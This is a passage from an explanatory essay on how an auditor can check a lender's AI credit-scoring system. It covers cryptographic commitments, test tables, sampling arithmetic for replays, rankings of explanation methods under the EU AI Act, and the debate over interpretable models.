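The lender can let the auditor inspect its model without publishing it. The Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets follows the same principle. The auditor can work on the lender's premises, run her own test cases on its computers and leave with only the results, but everyone else then has to trust her.

Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust:

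1. Before it decides any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, which is a digital fingerprint of the model combined with a long secret random number. The lender can't later find a different model that fits the fingerprint.
2. It sends each applicant her score and explanation.
3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can use this to confirm that the committed model gives that score for those inputs, and that the agreed method gives that explanation, without learning the model's weights.

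The random number helps keep small models secret. Without it, a competitor could try likely formulas for the invented scorecard until one matched the fingerprint. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues developed proofs of this kind for versions of LIME in *ExpProof* (2025) and tested them on neural networks and random forests, a type of tree ensemble.

The proof does not check the input data, so if a clerk typed 2 instead of 4, it confirms the correct score for the wrong number. For the explanation, it confirms only that LIME ran as agreed. With the earlier 80-point tree and a medium kernel, it would certify "income: 53 points" even though other kernels give 40 or 73. The lender could also train ten models and commit to the one with the most convenient explanations. It could choose LIME's random seed the same way, unless someone else supplies the seed after the commitment.

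Applicants also have to compare fingerprints, or the lender could commit to a different model for each of them. The proof doesn't cover business rules or loan officers. An inspector can check all of these, so inspection establishes more than the proof does. The proof is useful when people who can't see the model want to check that the lender hasn't swapped it.

### Claims, evidence and tests

An auditor should turn each of the lender's statements into a claim that could fail a test. The OCC similarly says a bank may state limits on AI systems "in terms that can be tested", according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

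| Claim | Evidence to require | Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded system produced these decisions | Decision records and stored model versions | Replay a random sample | The recorded outputs follow from the recorded inputs |
| The inputs were correct | Payslips, forms and employers' records | Trace sampled values to their source | The values match sources the lender didn't write |
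| The model doesn't respond to postcode | Query access | Change the postcode on sampled applications, alone and with related features | Few or no decisions depend on the postcodes tried |
| The letter gives the model's main reasons | Method, version, reference group, output scale and seed | Recompute the reasons, then change the named features and observe the score | The letter follows the stated method, and its reasons matter to the score |
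| The explanation is stable | The same, plus query access | Make small changes that barely move the score, and rerun with other seeds | The reasons don't depend on noise |
| The result doesn't depend on the software | Settings fixed in advance | Run two independent programs that answer the same question | An ordinary programming error is less likely |
| The audited model is the deployed one | Fingerprints, deployment logs and applicants' letters | Compare the fingerprints, then compare the audited model's answers with the letters | The copy matches what the public gets, for the cases checked |
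| A loan officer really reviews each case | Log of times and overrides | Plant some files with known errors and count how many the officer catches | Review can catch errors of that kind |
| The complex model was necessary | Both models' predictions on the same unseen cases | Recalculate the difference and its uncertainty | How much accuracy the complexity adds |

For language models, the tests should use altered files and repeated runs, because the model's own account of its reasons can be incomplete.

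The auditor should write down the settings and the pass marks before the lender learns which cases she has drawn. Otherwise the lender can choose the reference group that makes a penalty disappear, or decide afterwards that 80% agreement was good enough.

Passing a stability test does not show that an explanation is true. A method that gave "income" as the reason for every refusal would pass, even if the model ignored income. A true explanation can also change abruptly. If the model adds 80 points for incomes above 50 thousand, an applicant whose income drops from 50.1 to 49.9 thousand loses all 80, and her explanation should change with her score. The test therefore uses input changes that barely move the score.

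Comparing methods requires the same care. Gradients and SHAP disagreed about the scorecard, and neither was wrong. But if two programs calculate the same kind of Shapley value with the same reference applicants and get different results, one of them probably has an error. When methods that measure different things disagree, the auditor can run the model on the changes she cares about instead of arguing about which method is better.

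Matching fingerprints prove that two files are identical, but not that the lender uses the audited file for real applications, so the auditor also needs applicants' letters. She should repeat the comparison after each significant change to the model, its prompts or the supplier's service, because an audit in March shows little about a model the lender adopted in April.

### What 300 clean replays establish

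Suppose the lender refused 100,000 applications last year. The auditor draws 300 at random, replays them, and every recorded output comes out again. If a share *p* of all the records would fail, the chance of 300 clean replays is

(1 − p)^300

For p = 1%, this is about 4.9%. So if 1% or more of the records were faulty, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no mismatch, and she can report with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean replays:

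| Replays without a mismatch | Upper limit on the mismatch rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The lender's size hardly matters, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. But even if the sample has no mismatches, 1% of the year's 100,000 cases could still have one, which is 1,000 people. If she finds one mismatch in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and she should find out what caused the mismatch before drawing more cases.

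The limit holds only if the auditor draws the cases herself from a complete list. She can check that the list is complete by comparing it with the numbers on the application forms, because a lender that deletes its worst records will do very well on those that remain. A case with a missing record should count as a failure.

Rare groups need their own samples. If 2% of applicants have thin credit files, a random sample of 300 applicants will include about six of them. Six clean replays would still be compatible with a mismatch rate of 39% in that group. If the auditor has reason to worry about thin files, she should also draw a sample of 300 from that group.

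The same arithmetic works for samples of payslips and altered postcodes, but each sample supports only the claim it was used to test. For example, the 300 clean replays don't show that any of the incomes were correct.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

A lender still has to choose an explanation method, and it may point to a published ranking. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, gave ten methods scores from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability. They then decided which properties each part of the Act requires and averaged the scores:

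overall score = average of the scores for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, each scaled to a maximum of 1

A partial requirement gets half weight within its category. For Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, their scores give these results for five of the methods. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to extract if-then rules from a model.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity (few features) | Overall |
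|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the provider's technical documentation and for the information that deployers need. The ranking excludes methods that don't fit the legal purpose. For example, Anchors and LIME explain only single cases, so they can't document a whole system.

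These scores are the researchers' judgments. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that the scores only compare the listed methods with each other and don't prove compliance. When they changed the weights of the legal requirements by up to 0.2, the ranking stayed the same, but they didn't vary the methods' own scores, which matter more. If Anchors got 4 instead of 5 for using few features, it would fall from second place to below RuleSHAP and DiCE.

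SHAP's lead depends on full marks for two faithfulness scores, one for including every feature that matters and one for leaving out those that don't. The researchers gave those marks for exact SHAP values, but even exact observational SHAP credits a postcode that the model never uses, and a narrow reference group can hide a penalty for applying at night. They also gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, although Slack and colleagues mostly managed to hide a model's use of race from it. If SHAP got 3 for each faithfulness score and 1 for resisting manipulation, its overall score would be 0.60, behind Anchors, RuleSHAP and DiCE.

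An auditor can use the ranking to decide what to ask about a method, but she shouldn't accept "we use the top-rated method" as evidence about any refusal. Sovrano and colleagues also left out models that people can read directly, so the ranking doesn't show whether a lender needed a post-hoc method.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions usually shouldn't rely on post-hoc explanations of black-box models. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, she says, because if it matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

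Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. More generally, if a dataset allows many equally accurate models, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of the interpretable alternatives.

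The evidence from credit is less favourable to her. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets, and several complex ones, including random forests, predicted default better than logistic regression, the standard readable method. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the European Banking Authority describes a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, while Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute point out that complex models aren't always more accurate.

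An auditor can ask for the comparison on the lender's own data, so she doesn't have to settle the question in general. Suppose a complex model and a simple one predict the same 2,000 unseen cases. The complex model alone is right on 90 of them and the simple model alone on 70, so the complex model is one percentage point more accurate. But if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time, so the lender hasn't yet shown that it needs the complex model. If the gap held up over 50,000 cases, the complex model would make 500 fewer mistakes, and some people who could repay a loan would get one they would otherwise have been refused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues likewise warn that banning complex models could hurt customers as well as banks.

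There are other replies to Rudin. A model can be readable in principle but too long to follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can keep only about seven rules in mind. A scorecard that includes a "credit agency score" among its features hides a second model, the one that produces that score. Simple models often don't work well on photographs and free text. Readability also doesn't make a rule fair. The rule list for defendants treats young men differently from young women, although everyone can see that and object to it.

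Her milder proposal still holds. A lender's data are mostly tables of income, debts and payment history, where readable models tend to do well, so the lender should have to show what it gains from using any other kind. The lender can also choose a middle option, such as a complex model that its developers constrain so that the score never falls when income rises. The auditor can test this constraint by querying the model, and applicants know that a raise won't lower their score.

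### What to demand, and what not to

It would be wasteful to run every test on every system. The OCC's examples of what matters are the consequences of a failure and how much the system does on its own. A simple rules-based agent that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. For the invented lender, a proportionate set of demands might look like this:

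| | Sorting customers' emails | Refusing loans |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Purpose, owner, version and basic test results | Full system documentation, with validation by people who didn't build the model |
| Records | Enough to find and fix faults | Everything needed for a replay, kept until the time for a challenge has passed |
| Explanation | On complaint | Main reasons and recorded inputs for everyone refused |
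| Tests | Occasional spot checks | The tests in the earlier table, repeated after significant changes |
| Choice of model | Up to the lender | Comparison with a readable model |

The stakes of a decision depend on how badly a mistake could hurt someone, how easily the lender could undo it, and whether the person has alternatives. The amount of money involved is a poor guide. CK's case went to the EU's highest court over a phone contract for ten euros a month, and people without a phone have trouble finding work. The stakes can also change. If the email software starts pushing reports of fraud to the bottom of the queue, it no longer belongs in the left-hand column. Mayer Brown quotes a similar warning from the OCC, that a system approved for internal research may need another review before it influences decisions.

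The auditor can ask the lender how a large network's answer changes when particular facts change, and she can check the response. She shouldn't demand a complete causal account of how the network reached its answer, because nobody can yet give one, and a lender under pressure to produce it will probably offer a plausible story instead. If the lender can't say how a model that refuses people loans responds to changed facts, the auditor can reasonably require it to use a simpler model.

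The auditor also should not require every explanation to be intuitive. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch supervisors on a rule that requires the results of banks' capital models to be "plausible and intuitive". AI can produce unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates. In an audit of explanations, such a rule would favor plausible reasons over faithful ones.

Few refused applicants would benefit from receiving the source code. The code for training a neural network may look almost the same whether or not the finished model penalises a postcode, because the penalty is in the weights. The code should go to someone who can run it. An applicant is helped more by her recorded inputs, the actual reasons for her refusal and a way to challenge both.

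### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Meeting these requirements costs lenders money. Once the records exist, a computer can run 300 replays in minutes, but tracing the inputs for 300 applications at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, or about two weeks of one person's work. A large lender can afford that every year. A small one could trace 59 and accept a limit of 5%, or use a scorecard and avoid the tests that only a complex model needs. Much of the cost comes from the lender's choice of model, so it is reasonable for the lender to bear it. Supervisors will have costs too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisory staff will need training to understand what firms submit.

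Secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees the model, but not to refuse all access, since an auditor can inspect it under a duty of confidentiality. A lender that bought its model may not have the right to let anyone inspect it unless the contract provides for audits. If a supplier refuses such terms, the lender can choose another supplier.

The last objection is that people will game any system they understand. Some of what lenders call gaming is harmless, for example when an applicant pays off a debt because she has learned that it counts. If she lies about her years in the job, the lender can ask for a letter from her employer. Some features do stop working once people know about them. Applicants could avoid the penalty for applying late at night by applying at noon, but a feature that easy to change was a weak reason to refuse anyone a loan. The objection is stronger for fraud detection,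 where criminals can learn from a published rule what to avoid, so the lender can reasonably share the details only with the auditor.

Lenders can game audits too. If the auditor always tests postcode and gender, a lender may tune its model to pass those tests and neglect other features. The auditor can publish the kinds of test she uses, but she should draw the cases after the lender has locked its records and randomly choose some of the features to change.
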